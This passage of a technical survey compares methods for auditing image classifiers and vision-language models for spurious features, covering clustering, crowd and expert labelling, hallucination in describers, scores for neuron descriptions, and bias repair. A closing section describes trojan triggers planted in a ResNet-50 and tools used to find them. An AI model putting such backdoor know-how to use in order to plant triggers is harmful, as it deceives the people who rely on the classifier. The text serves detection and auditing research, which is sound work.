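GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds unlabeled subgroups by clustering a classifier's activations, without using heat maps. It trains an ordinary classifier, takes the activations near the end of the network for every training image, compresses them to fewer dimensions and clusters them separately within each class. The clusters can then replace the group labels that GroupDRO needs.

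On Waterbirds, this should ideally split the waterbirds into those on water and those on land. The split is possible only if the activations contain information about the background. Finding the split doesn't show that the background affects the score, because the last layer may give that information little weight. Small clusters are also hard to find, and few of the training set's waterbirds are on land.

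Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, cluster parts of images instead. Their method, RaVL, audits VLMs such as CLIP that someone has fine-tuned on a specialised collection of images and text, and not ordinary classifiers. These VLMs classify an image by choosing the class name closest to it, so text is part of the target. But the features RaVL finds are groups of image regions without names. It works like this:

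1. RaVL divides labelled images into regions and uses the VLM to turn each region into a vector.
2. It clusters the vectors. One cluster might contain flowers and another might contain wings.
3. For each cluster, it looks at misclassified images from classes that the VLM gets wrong more often when the cluster is present. It calculates how often the region most similar to the wrong label belongs to the cluster, and drops the cluster if this share is below 25% for every class.
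4. It ranks the remaining clusters by how much their presence changes accuracy.

For each class, step 4 uses

gap = w × (accuracy with the cluster − accuracy without it)

The weight w is twice the smaller group's share of the class, so a gap based on only a few images counts for less. Suppose a VLM has learned to associate flowers with butterflies. In an invented test set, it correctly classifies 95% of the 80 butterflies with flowers and 55% of the 20 without. The weight is 2 × 20/100 = 0.4, so the weighted gap is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. It correctly classifies 30% of the 10 beetles with flowers and 90% of the 90 without. The weight is 2 × 10/100 = 0.2, so the weighted gap is 0.2 × (−0.60) = −0.12. RaVL adds the absolute values of the weighted gaps, which gives the flower cluster a score of 0.28.

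Varma and colleagues tested RaVL on 654 fine-tuned VLMs with known spurious features. Some had learned to associate a red rectangle with a handwritten digit or an item of clothing, and others to associate two things found in everyday photographs. They measured precision at ten, the percentage of a method's top ten results that match the planted spurious feature. RaVL averaged 61.8%, compared with 19.3% for GEORGE and 21.2% for a random ranking.

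The abstract reports a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, which is the random ranking. All four published methods in the comparison scored below that baseline on average. Several of those methods look for groups of whole images, so a test that requires finding the exact region favours RaVL. For the 168 VLMs with the strongest spurious correlations, one published method beat chance with a score of 42.0, but RaVL scored 91.1.

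RaVL was less precise on real photographs, scoring 46.0 on the 171 tests that used them with one version of CLIP. Ranking clusters by the weighted gap alone gave a precision of 40.9, and ranking them by the plain difference in accuracy, without the weight, gave 21.2. Most of the improvement over the plain difference therefore came from the weight, which is a simple correction for small groups.

RaVL can find only features that fit inside a region and appear in several images. A slight colour cast over the whole picture would affect every region, so it would probably not form a separate cluster.

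### Paying people to label activations

Salient ImageNet has people judge one activation at a time, which avoids clustering. For each activation, Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers heat maps and exaggerated versions of the images that produced its highest values. The workers labelled the activation core if it responded to the main object, or spurious if it responded to a separate object or the background.

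Five workers judged each activation, so the 1,160 activations in the first version required 5,800 judgements. At the same rate, the 5,000 activations in the version that covers all of ImageNet would require 25,000. The labels are reusable, because a judgement about an activation can apply to every image that strongly excites it. Dammu and Shah accept that the labels generalise well, but still count the need for crowd workers as a significant cost. A new classifier has different activations, so an auditor would have to collect new labels for it.

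Choosing between "main object" and "background" is easier than finding the right name for a feature, but it gives the auditor less information. The label "background" for a duck classifier does not distinguish water from reeds. Someone has to look at the images again to find out which one the classifier responds to.

### Dermatologists and five skin classifiers

Most crowd workers could not name a pattern in a skin lesion, so DeGrave, Cai and colleagues gave this task to two dermatologists, each with six years of experience. Their study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audits five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking lesions, including two from smartphone apps. Nature Biomedical Engineering published it in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

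For each photograph, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists saw the two side by side, without knowing their labels or which classifier was used. Each dermatologist independently recorded which version looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. They answered in free text for the first 100 pairs. The researchers turned those answers into a list of attributes for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could add to it.

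The study used 192 photographs, 92 from ordinary cameras and 100 from a dermoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. With five classifiers, that makes 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so one reader would need about 24 hours for all of them.

The most common difference was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The classifiers usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as doctors do. The exception was the ModelDerm classifier on dermoscope images, a type that was not in its training data. The dermatologists also noted the number of colours in the lesion, irregular networks of pigment and a blue-white veil, which is a known sign of melanoma.

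Other differences were in the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. Some of these features affected different classifiers in opposite directions. DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing that doctors commonly use these background features as signs. The dermatologists could name the differences, but medical knowledge did not fully explain why the classifiers would respond to them.

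The two readers usually agreed on whether an attribute differed and in which direction, but not on how often it differed, so the counts are at best a rough guide to each attribute's importance. Both readers also disagreed with ModelDerm more often than chance would predict about which dermoscope image in a pair looked more malignant.

In one case, the images were not enough to identify the cause. The malignant version often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The classifier could be responding to skin tone, or to lighting or camera settings. The generator may mix these together, so a dermatologist looking at the pair cannot separate them. The researchers later changed the brightness of photographs directly, but the results depended heavily on how they did it.

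Pinkness was easier to test because a formula can shift a photograph's colour without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscope images this way. Pinker images received more benign predictions from one classifier and more malignant predictions from another, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The test also supports reading "pinker background skin" as a change in the whole image's colour balance rather than a property of the skin.

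### A panel for eight medical tasks

Each of those pairs could differ in several ways at once. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, which later appeared in eBioMedicine, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to show experts one attribute at a time. Their method, StylEx, trains a generator to redraw each image so that the new version looks like the original and gets a similar output from the target classifier. This pushes the generator to reproduce the details the classifier uses, including subtle ones that an ordinary generator might leave out.

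The generator has many internal settings, each of which ideally controls one visual attribute. StylEx raises and lowers each setting and records how the classifier's prediction changes. For each class, it selects the settings that most often change the prediction by more than 0.15, and drops any that push the prediction in opposite directions. Experts then see images with one attribute increased or decreased.

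Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks:

- in photographs of the outside of the eye: cataracts, high blood sugar and low haemoglobin;
- in photographs of the retina: sex, high blood pressure and smoking;
- in chest X-rays: abnormality and race or ethnicity.

The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, an ophthalmologist for the eye photographs and a radiologist for the X-rays. The medical specialists suggested what each attribute showed, and the full panel discussed why it might be useful to the classifier.

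Some attributes were familiar signs, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart. Others had little to do with disease. Underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of abnormality, and eye makeup with predictions of low haemoglobin. The makeup association may exist because women have lower haemoglobin on average and wear makeup more often. Lang and colleagues included people from other fields because an ophthalmologist could describe the dark line along the eyelid correctly and still look for a medical explanation.

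The panel also saw previously unknown differences in the retina associated with sex. These findings have no established explanation. The study presents its interpretations as hypotheses for further research and cautions that the method is not designed to infer causes. The panel reached its interpretations by discussion, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement between two dermatologists who worked separately. But discussion can also correct a mistake that one reader would have made alone.

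### When a person chooses the wrong name

People can misname a group of images for the same reasons a VLM can. They notice what is familiar, they may see several properties that always occur together, and they usually don't test the alternatives. For example, "hurdles" is the obvious name for SpRAy's hurdle cluster, but a classifier that responds to any set of horizontal bars could produce similar heat maps.

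Even specialists' terms are less precise than they sound. DeGrave and colleagues refer to one difference in the background skin as "more textured skin", "skin grooves" and "reticulation" (a net-like pattern). They also combined the dermatologists' phrases "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" into a single attribute. These names suggest different explanations. Grooves could indicate the patient's age, sun exposure or the part of the body photographed, while a net-like pattern need not indicate any of these.

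Another expert can go back to the images, which a purely written report doesn't allow. A second dermatologist who doubts the word "grooves" can inspect the same pairs and suggest a better one. This doesn't help if the generator drew the wrong thing, and a second opinion is still only an interpretation. The colour experiment could test "pinker" because colour is easy to change by itself. DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to change most of the other attributes separately, such as by adding an irregular pigment network without altering anything else.

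## Testing whether a generated description is true

Someone who has only the text of a generated description has to derive predictions from it to check whether it is true. The description can be false because it misdescribes the images, or because it describes them correctly but is still wrong about the classifier.

### Errors that the describer adds

VLMs sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, as the tests in *Partition-Aware Unlearning* showed. Researchers call this hallucination. In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) also count wrong properties, wrong relations between objects and wrong settings as hallucination. For example, a model may call a lemon purple because there is an aubergine in the same picture.

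Park and colleagues asked a VLM yes-or-no questions about things that often occur together, and the correct answer to half of them was "yes". When the wording made a wrong setting seem likely, the model answered "yes" 81% of the time and was right only 35% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly answered about 4% of the questions whose answer was "no". The questions were meant to mislead, so ordinary captions should contain fewer such errors. But spurious features are often settings, so an auditor could easily mistake an invented setting for a real finding.

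A model's expectations from language can also override what is in the image. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave VLMs a picture and a sentence with a missing word. One sentence was "Some women are playing … on the beach", and its picture showed women playing soccer and some men playing volleyball. The researchers selected cases in which a model predicted the wrong word from the text alone. They then compared the cases in which the model kept that answer when given the picture with those in which it corrected it.

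When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word, it still confirmed 92.9% of the time that the right thing, such as soccer, was in the picture. It also confirmed the correct relationship, such as women playing soccer, 87.5% of the time. But it rejected the false alternative, women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% when it had corrected the word. Qwen2.5-VL 7B and two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 rejected the false alternative 25–30% of the time when they kept the wrong word and 53–61% when they corrected it.

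Fang and colleagues conclude that a model must be able to exclude the misleading cue as well as recognise the right evidence. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of the result, because "yes" was correct for the first two kinds of question and "no" for the third. Either way, asking a describer only whether a feature is present is a poor check on its captions.

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether the visual evidence disappears before the model answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B all scored near zero on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The researchers then trained an image generator to redraw pictures from each model's final image tokens, the vectors that represent the picture in the last layer of its language model. They trained the generator only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add an extra leg on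 its own.

Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the unusual number in 93.4% of those for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% for each of the other two models. The evidence was therefore present in the final image tokens, but the models did not use it in their answers. A trained generator may extract information that the language model cannot read, and all three models are small. Still, the result suggests that a better image network would not be enough to prevent these errors. These errors are a particular problem for audits, which look for details that a describer may not expect.

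Errors can also enter when a model summarises many captions. If a hospital tag appears in three of 50 captions, a summary of what the images share will probably omit it, even if the tag determined the score in those three. The evidence for this loss is less direct. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA 1.5 caption small pieces of photographs and Gemma models describe what the captions had in common. The most common words in the descriptions were mostly generic. The researchers warn that captioning discards visual information but did not count how many rare details disappeared.

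There are two ways a description can miss a feature that has no common word. The describer may detect the feature but output the nearest familiar word, or the image network may discard it first. When Li and colleagues redrew pictures from the tokens, the animals kept their shapes and main colours but lost fine texture. The researchers had limited their test to coarse properties because earlier research had found that image networks discard fine textures and small objects. If a classifier responds to film grain, the describer's language model may never receive information about it.

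### Predicting scores on generated images

A describer can report every image correctly and still be wrong about the classifier. Researchers can check a description by generating new images from it and predicting which will score high and which will score low. Predictiveness is the share of correct predictions. SAIA uses a similar comparison to decide whether to accept a description. Because the classifier has to score new images, this check tests the classifier as well as the text.

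A false description can pass a test that uses generated images. Suppose a classifier responds only to snow, but its generated description is "huskies". An auditor generates ten pictures of huskies, which should score high if the description is right, and ten of other dogs, which should score low. The image generator puts nine of the huskies in snow, because huskies often appear in snow in its training photographs. It also puts two of the other dogs in snow. The classifier gives high scores to nine of the huskies and low scores to eight of the other dogs, so 17 of the 20 predictions are correct.

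The description's predictiveness is 0.85, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.95, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The interval accounts for chance variation between images but not for the generator's tendency to put huskies in snow. More images from the same generator would therefore only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. With 170 correct predictions out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 0.79 to 0.89.

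### The crossed test

The auditor has to vary the dog and the snow separately to expose the error. A crossed test does this by using every combination of the two features. The table shows invented average scores for ten images of each combination.

| | On snow | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| No husky | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Replacing grass with snow raises the score by 0.75 whether or not there is a husky. Adding a husky raises it by 0.05 on either background. If every image scores close to its group's average, "huskies" now gives the right prediction for 20 of the 40 images, no better than guessing, while "snow" does so for all 40.

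The same four groups can show how the classifier combines the two features. If it needed both, only huskies on snow would score high. If either were enough, only the pictures with neither would score low. SAIA had trouble finding cases where either feature was enough. A crossed test would reveal them, but only if the auditor already suspected both features.

The balanced test set of Waterbirds is a crossed test of this kind, and its makers knew what every picture contained. If an image generator makes the pictures, someone has to check that the huskies meant to be on grass are on grass. A VLM is risky for this check because it may associate huskies with snow and report snow that isn't there. A person can check 40 pictures in a few minutes.

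The result would not show that the name is correct either. To rule out a response to any white ground, the auditor would need pictures of white sand or a white floor. Testing every combination of suspected features soon requires many images, because each extra feature doubles the number of groups. Four features would need 16 groups, or 160 images at ten per group.

### CoSy's comparison with ordinary photographs

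Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, developed a standard way to compare descriptions of neurons. It has three steps:

1. An image generator draws pictures from the description.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the method records the neuron's activation for each image.
3. Two scores measure how far the activations for the generated pictures exceed those for the control photographs.

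The first score is the AUC, here the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph. The second is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (average for generated pictures − average for control photographs) ÷ standard deviation for control photographs

If the generated pictures average 3.0 and the control photographs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the MAD is 4. *LINE* (2026) applies CoSy to descriptions of neurons in vision models. LINE also generates pictures while searching for its descriptions, so its scores may benefit if the search and the CoSy evaluation use similar generators. MAIA's scores may have benefited in the same way.

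Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers, using the class name as the true description. The average AUC was 0.98–0.99 for class names and 0.44–0.49 for randomly chosen ones, so CoSy can distinguish a good description from an unrelated one. But the check did not include near misses, such as "huskies" for a neuron that responds to snow. It is also valid only if the output for a class responds to what the class name means, which is what an audit is supposed to find out.

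CoSy would probably give "huskies" a high score even if the neuron responds to snow. Suppose 90% of the generated huskies stand in snow, and each of these pictures activates the neuron more strongly than 97% of the control photographs do. If the remaining 10% activate it no differently from typical control photographs, the AUC is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.92. The control set contains little snow, with or without dogs, so the comparison hardly tests whether the neuron responds to snow rather than huskies.

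A true description can also fail the test if the image generator cannot draw it. On a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.95 and MILAN's had 0.44. Kopf and colleagues think MILAN scored poorly partly because it produced abstract phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw. They add that people should be able to understand a description, so difficulty in drawing it is also evidence about its quality. An auditor may still find a vague description of a real feature more useful than a clear one that names the wrong feature.

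### Which scores test the classifier

CoSy and predictiveness require the network to process new images. Other scores assess the wording without running the network. The table summarises the main kinds of score.

| Score | What it compares | Does it test the classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictiveness | Predicted and actual scores for generated images | Yes, for features the generator can draw separately |
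| CoSy | Activations for generated and control images | Yes, with the same limit |
| Simulation | Activations predicted from the description and actual activations | Yes, if the simulator reads the images correctly |
| Ratings of top images | The description and the images that activate a neuron most | Only through the choice of images |
| Ratings of a report | The text and what the rater knows or expects | No |
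| Language model as judge | The text and a reference answer, or the judge's expectations | No |

A judge is useful when a detector is built to rely on a known feature, as in SAIA's benchmark, because the judge can compare the description with that feature. Without a known answer, the judge can assess only whether the text is clear and plausible. "Huskies" would be a plausible description of what a sled-dog classifier responds to, whether or not it was true. DEXTER's raters, both people and GPT-4, had been told about the bias but never tested the classifier.

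Ratings of how well a description fits a neuron's top images are weaker evidence about the network. If all of those images show huskies in snow, raters will agree that "huskies" fits them, even if the neuron is responding to the snow. Kopf and colleagues criticise this kind of study because it measures how well the text matches the most activating images, which may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour.

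### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A score can test the network and still favour the wrong kind of description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds only to pets. The dataset has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They calculate three scores for each description:

- Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description.
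- Precision is the share of fitting images that activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" has the same perfect recall as "pet", and "dog" and "cat" have the same perfect precision as "pet". Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other descriptions. Asking people whether a description fits a neuron's top images amounts to measuring recall, so they could approve of "animal" every time.

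Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for 18 scores. Both start from labels that show which images fit the correct description. The missing labels test removes half of these labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often some of the scores fell when tested on real neurons in vision and language models.

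| Score | Fell when the description was too narrow | Fell when it was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (ratings of top images) | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC as used in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The failures mostly involve features that are rare in the dataset. Suppose 100 of 50,000 photographs show snow, and a neuron's activation is 5 for those and 0 for the rest. The difference in average activation between photographs labelled as snow and the others is 5. If half of the snow photographs lose their labels, the labelled ones still average 5, and the 50 unlabelled ones raise the other group's average only to about 0.005. The difference falls from 5 to about 4.995, so a description that misses half of the neuron's feature scores almost as well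 as a complete one.

Accuracy fails both tests because most photographs neither show the feature nor activate the neuron, and almost any description matches the neuron's response on those. Five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave almost the same results.

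Tests on generated images have a more basic problem because the auditor generates pictures that fit the description but does not look for other pictures that activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour descriptions that are too narrow and should not be the only evidence that a description is true. These tests include the one Rott Shaham and colleagues used for MAIA, so MAIA's scores on generated images may not reflect its tendency to write overly specific descriptions.

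A score must pass both checks to be reliable, but passing them is not enough. A high correlation across real photographs does not establish what causes the classifier's response. If huskies and snow nearly always appeared together in a dataset, the correlation could not show which of them the classifier was responding to.

### Testing beyond the highest activations

A neuron that responds to snow may be most active for huskies in deep snow and moderately active for ski slopes and snowy streets. A test that used only the top images would miss the moderate activations, which would show that the description "huskies" is wrong. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore had crowd workers mark which images fit a description, and measured how well the workers' answers correlated with the neuron's activations across the whole dataset.

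The simplest test would be to ask three people about every image in ImageNet's validation set, but this would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample would be cheaper but would often contain no images that fit the description. The researchers instead used importance sampling, choosing images more often if the neuron's activation was unusually high and SigLIP matched them to the description. To correct for this, they counted an image one-twentieth as much if it was 20 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings.

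Workers also answered wrongly about 13% of the time in a pilot study of five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". This is a serious problem for rare concepts. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 for each class. If one worker judged each image at this error rate, then for a concept that matches one class, about 44 of the 50 matching images would correctly get a "yes", but about 6,500 other images would wrongly get one too.

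The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the image is to fit the description. If the prior is 1% and two workers say "yes", the probability rises only to about 31%, because two mistakes are still more likely than a rare match. If the prior is 50%, the same two answers raise it to about 98%. One version of the study gave every image a prior of 1%. The other used SigLIP to set the prior for each image, which cut the ratings needed to about a fifth of what other ways of combining them required.

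The final study tested descriptions from five methods for 100 neurons in each of two networks. It used 90 images per description and two workers per image, which cost 72 cents per description and $720 in total. Without the two improvements, it would have cost an estimated $108,000. The pilot study suggested that each correlation would be off by about 12% on average with SigLIP's prior and 16% with the uniform prior.

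| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations was the only one of the five designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. It can combine several concepts, but this study limited it to one. The researchers suggest that methods that use language models, such as MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did less well because they concentrate on the highest activations and their quality varies between neurons. All the correlations are low, so a single phrase from even the best method accounts for only a small part of how these neurons behave.

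The ranking is not fully independent of the tools. The winning version of Linear Explanations used SigLIP to find its descriptions, and SigLIP also helped choose the images and supplied one of the priors. With only two workers per image, that prior can decide the outcome when they disagree, because one "yes" and one "no" cancel out. Linear Explanations still came first with the uniform prior, but by less. On the ResNet-50, it scored 0.178, compared with 0.158 for Describe-and-Dissect. Members of the same research group also developed three of the five methods, including the winner. The workers were not experts, so the study may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge.

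### Simulating activations from text

Simulation replaces the crowd workers with a model, which uses a description of a neuron to predict the neuron's activation for each input. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bills and colleagues introduced this method for language models in 2023, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older GPT-2 XL.

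In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the same descriptions in two ways. One test checked whether a neuron activated on all the inputs fitting its description and on no others. The other checked whether changing the neuron changed the language model's behaviour as the description implied. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

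Poor descriptions could get high simulation scores partly because of how the inputs were chosen. Half were the inputs that activated the neuron most and half were random, a mixture that often fails to lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad. The second test addresses a separate question, which also matters for image classifiers because even a well-described neuron may have almost no weight in the class score.

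Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to images in September 2026. They studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a longer list of numbers. Ideally, only a few of these are active at a time, and each corresponds to one recognisable concept. The test replaces the images with captions:

1. LLaVA 1.5 captions each piece of a photograph after a four-by-four grid has divided it into 16.
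2. For one unit of the autoencoder, a Gemma model receives the captions and activations from five highly activating images and describes what the unit responds to.
3. Gemma then receives this description and the captions from five other highly activating images and five random ones. It predicts the unit's activation for every piece.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

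Gemma never sees the photographs, so the captions have to contain the information it needs. To check whether they did, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions between the pieces. With the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. This is good evidence that the captions contain information about the activations, but it doesn't show that they contain enough to describe a unit precisely.

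A user study compared Gemma with people on two units, which responded to branches and water. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores and people's scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from weak to strong. With only two units, the study gives little evidence about units that are harder to name. Gemma's scores were higher than the participants' average, at 0.66 compared with 0.51 for branches and 0.88 compared with 0.63 for water.

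Average scores for the 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A low score could mean that a unit has no clear concept, that LLaVA missed the relevant detail, that Gemma's description was too general or that Gemma applied it badly. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot separate these causes. A high score is also ambiguous, because the test mixes top and random images, as the test for text models does. For a unit that responds to branches, the description "plants" might score almost as well as "branches" if few of the random images contain plants. Scoring each piece of an image separately should help a little, since even a highly activating image usually has some pieces without the feature.

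Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer VLMs could describe the units and predict their activations directly from the images. This would avoid losing information in captioning, but it could bring back the problem that Fang and colleagues found. A VLM given the description that a unit responds to water may treat every beach photograph as containing water, even one that shows only sand.

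## Comparing and combining the two kinds of audit

An auditor who has tested one description still doesn't know whether a different kind of audit would have found more. Finding out requires running audits with and without words on the same classifiers. The closest thing to a shared test is Carnemolla and colleagues' table comparing DEXTER with other ways of repairing a biased classifier.

### Repairing the same two biases

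To repair a Waterbirds classifier, DEXTER starts with the four words it found for each class, such as "harbor" for waterbirds and "woods" for landbirds. CLIP compares each image in the dataset with the average vector of each class's words. If a photograph labelled "waterbird" is closer to the landbird words, it goes into the group of waterbirds on land. GroupDRO then trains a new classifier with these groups. Although DEXTER finds its words without any data, the repair requires the dataset's images and class labels.

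The table gives worst-group accuracy after each repair. CNC, or Correct-n-Contrast, is a contrastive training method.

| Method | Uses words | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| GEORGE | No | 54.9% | 76.2% |
| JTT | No | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| CNC | No | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| LADDER | Yes | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| B2T | Yes | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DEXTER | Yes | 91.3% | 90.5% |
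| GroupDRO with the true groups | No | 90.0% | 89.9% |

On both datasets, the three methods that use words (B2T, DEXTER and LADDER) did better than GEORGE, JTT and CNC, though LADDER beat CNC by only 0.4 points on CelebA. These scores don't isolate the effect of the words, because the training procedures differ. The fairest comparison is between GEORGE, B2T and DEXTER, which all give inferred groups to GroupDRO, while JTT, CNC and LADDER retrain in other ways. B2T and DEXTER beat GEORGE by at least 35 points on CelebA and 14 on Waterbirds.

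The scores also measure how well the new classifier performs, not whether a description of the old one is true. DEXTER and B2T scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than GroupDRO with the true groups. Groups inferred from words can't be more accurate than the true ones, so these slight leads must come from something else, such as chance or different training settings. DEXTER's 0.9-point lead over B2T on CelebA is no larger than the spread reported for B2T alone.

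Two of DEXTER's four words for blond hair were "person" and "head", which fit almost every photograph in CelebA. Those two words would be useless in an audit report, but the repair still worked. Sagawa and colleagues had already shown that a repair can succeed with the wrong attribute by using lipstick in place of gender.

Carnemolla and colleagues also measured how well the words sort images into the known groups, which is closer to a test of the words themselves. On the harder of two classes, DEXTER had an F1-score of 0.76 and B2T had 0.75. DEXTER's score fell to 0.66 when the researchers used the five words that came up most often during its search. The result depends partly on the choice of words from the search.

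Both biases are also easy to name. CLIP was trained on many captions that mention lakes, forests, men and women, so it can sort photographs by these words. The comparison doesn't include a bias like film grain, for which CLIP might have no useful word. A method that clusters activations could have the advantage there.

### Searching for planted flaws

A more direct comparison plants a flaw in a classifier and measures which tools help people find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans. A trojan makes a classifier give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears in the image. The researchers planted 12 in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on altered ImageNet data:

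- Four patch triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. With a smiley emoji, for example, the classifier answered "bullfrog".
- Four style triggers redrew the whole photograph in a texture such as wood grain or elephant skin.
- Four natural triggers were everyday objects. The classifier learned to label photographs containing a fork "cicada".

The patch triggers worked on at least 92% of test images, compared with 31–43% for the natural ones.

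Nine tools tried to reconstruct the triggers without photographs that contained them. Most searched for a picture or patch that would make the classifier give the wrong label, and none produced text. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any one tool. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools and scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin.

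None of the tools worked for the style triggers. This is disappointing for language-free audits, which should handle features like a texture across the whole picture better than captions do. People didn't even have to name the texture, because the answer options were pictures. Either the tools failed to reproduce the styles or people couldn't recognise them in the results.

Heat maps did poorly even on an easier task. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger, checking whether the maps highlighted it. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all.

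The researchers also had CLIP take the multiple-choice test. It did worse than people and was less consistent. CLIP is an old model, but the result is a reason to check any audit in which a VLM replaces the person who interprets the pictures.

### Hit rates with and without text

A follow-up included tools that produce text. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges on the same trojaned network. The first was to help people identify the 12 known trojans more than 49% of the time, the rate with the best earlier tool. RFLA-Gen2, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier, set the new record.

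In the second challenge, entrants had to find four secret natural triggers by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Output | Triggers found | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 of 4 | None |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated images | 4 of 4 | None |
| Prototype Generation | Generated images | 3 of 4 | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Generated images and text | 3 of 4 | Basket |
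| SNAFUE | Natural images | 1 of 4 | Barrel, white dog, boxing gloves |

The two entries that used text were right in 7 of 8 guesses, and the three that used only images were right in 8 of 12. With so few guesses, this difference could easily be due to chance. Among the image-only entries, the worst identified one of the four triggers and the best identified all four, so the choice of tool mattered more than whether it used text.

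The successful entries had something else in common. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, using a linear map from CLIP, and calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the class score. It does the same for an ordinary ImageNet network and ranks the words by the difference:

trojan score = sensitivity of the trojaned network − sensitivity of the ordinary network

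Suppose the class is "punching bag" and, using invented numbers, the sensitivity to "boxing gloves" is 0.9 in both networks, while the sensitivity to "potted plant" is 0.5 in the trojaned network and 0.1 in the ordinary one. Boxing gloves have the higher sensitivity, but their trojan score is 0, compared with 0.4 for potted plants. SNAFUE's actual guess for this trojan was "boxing gloves", which a classifier could learn to associate with punching bags from normal photographs.

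RFLA-Gen2 also compared the trojaned network with a clean one, a step not mentioned in the descriptions of the other three entries. Access to a clean network may therefore explain the two perfect results better than the choice between words and images does. An auditor who downloads a bird classifier seldom has a clean copy to compare it with.

Prototype Generation reports a related problem. In searches for images with the highest possible class score, the ordinary features of the class tended to obscure the trojan. DEXTER also searches for images that the classifier confidently assigns to a class, so a strong ordinary feature could keep it from finding a weaker shortcut too.

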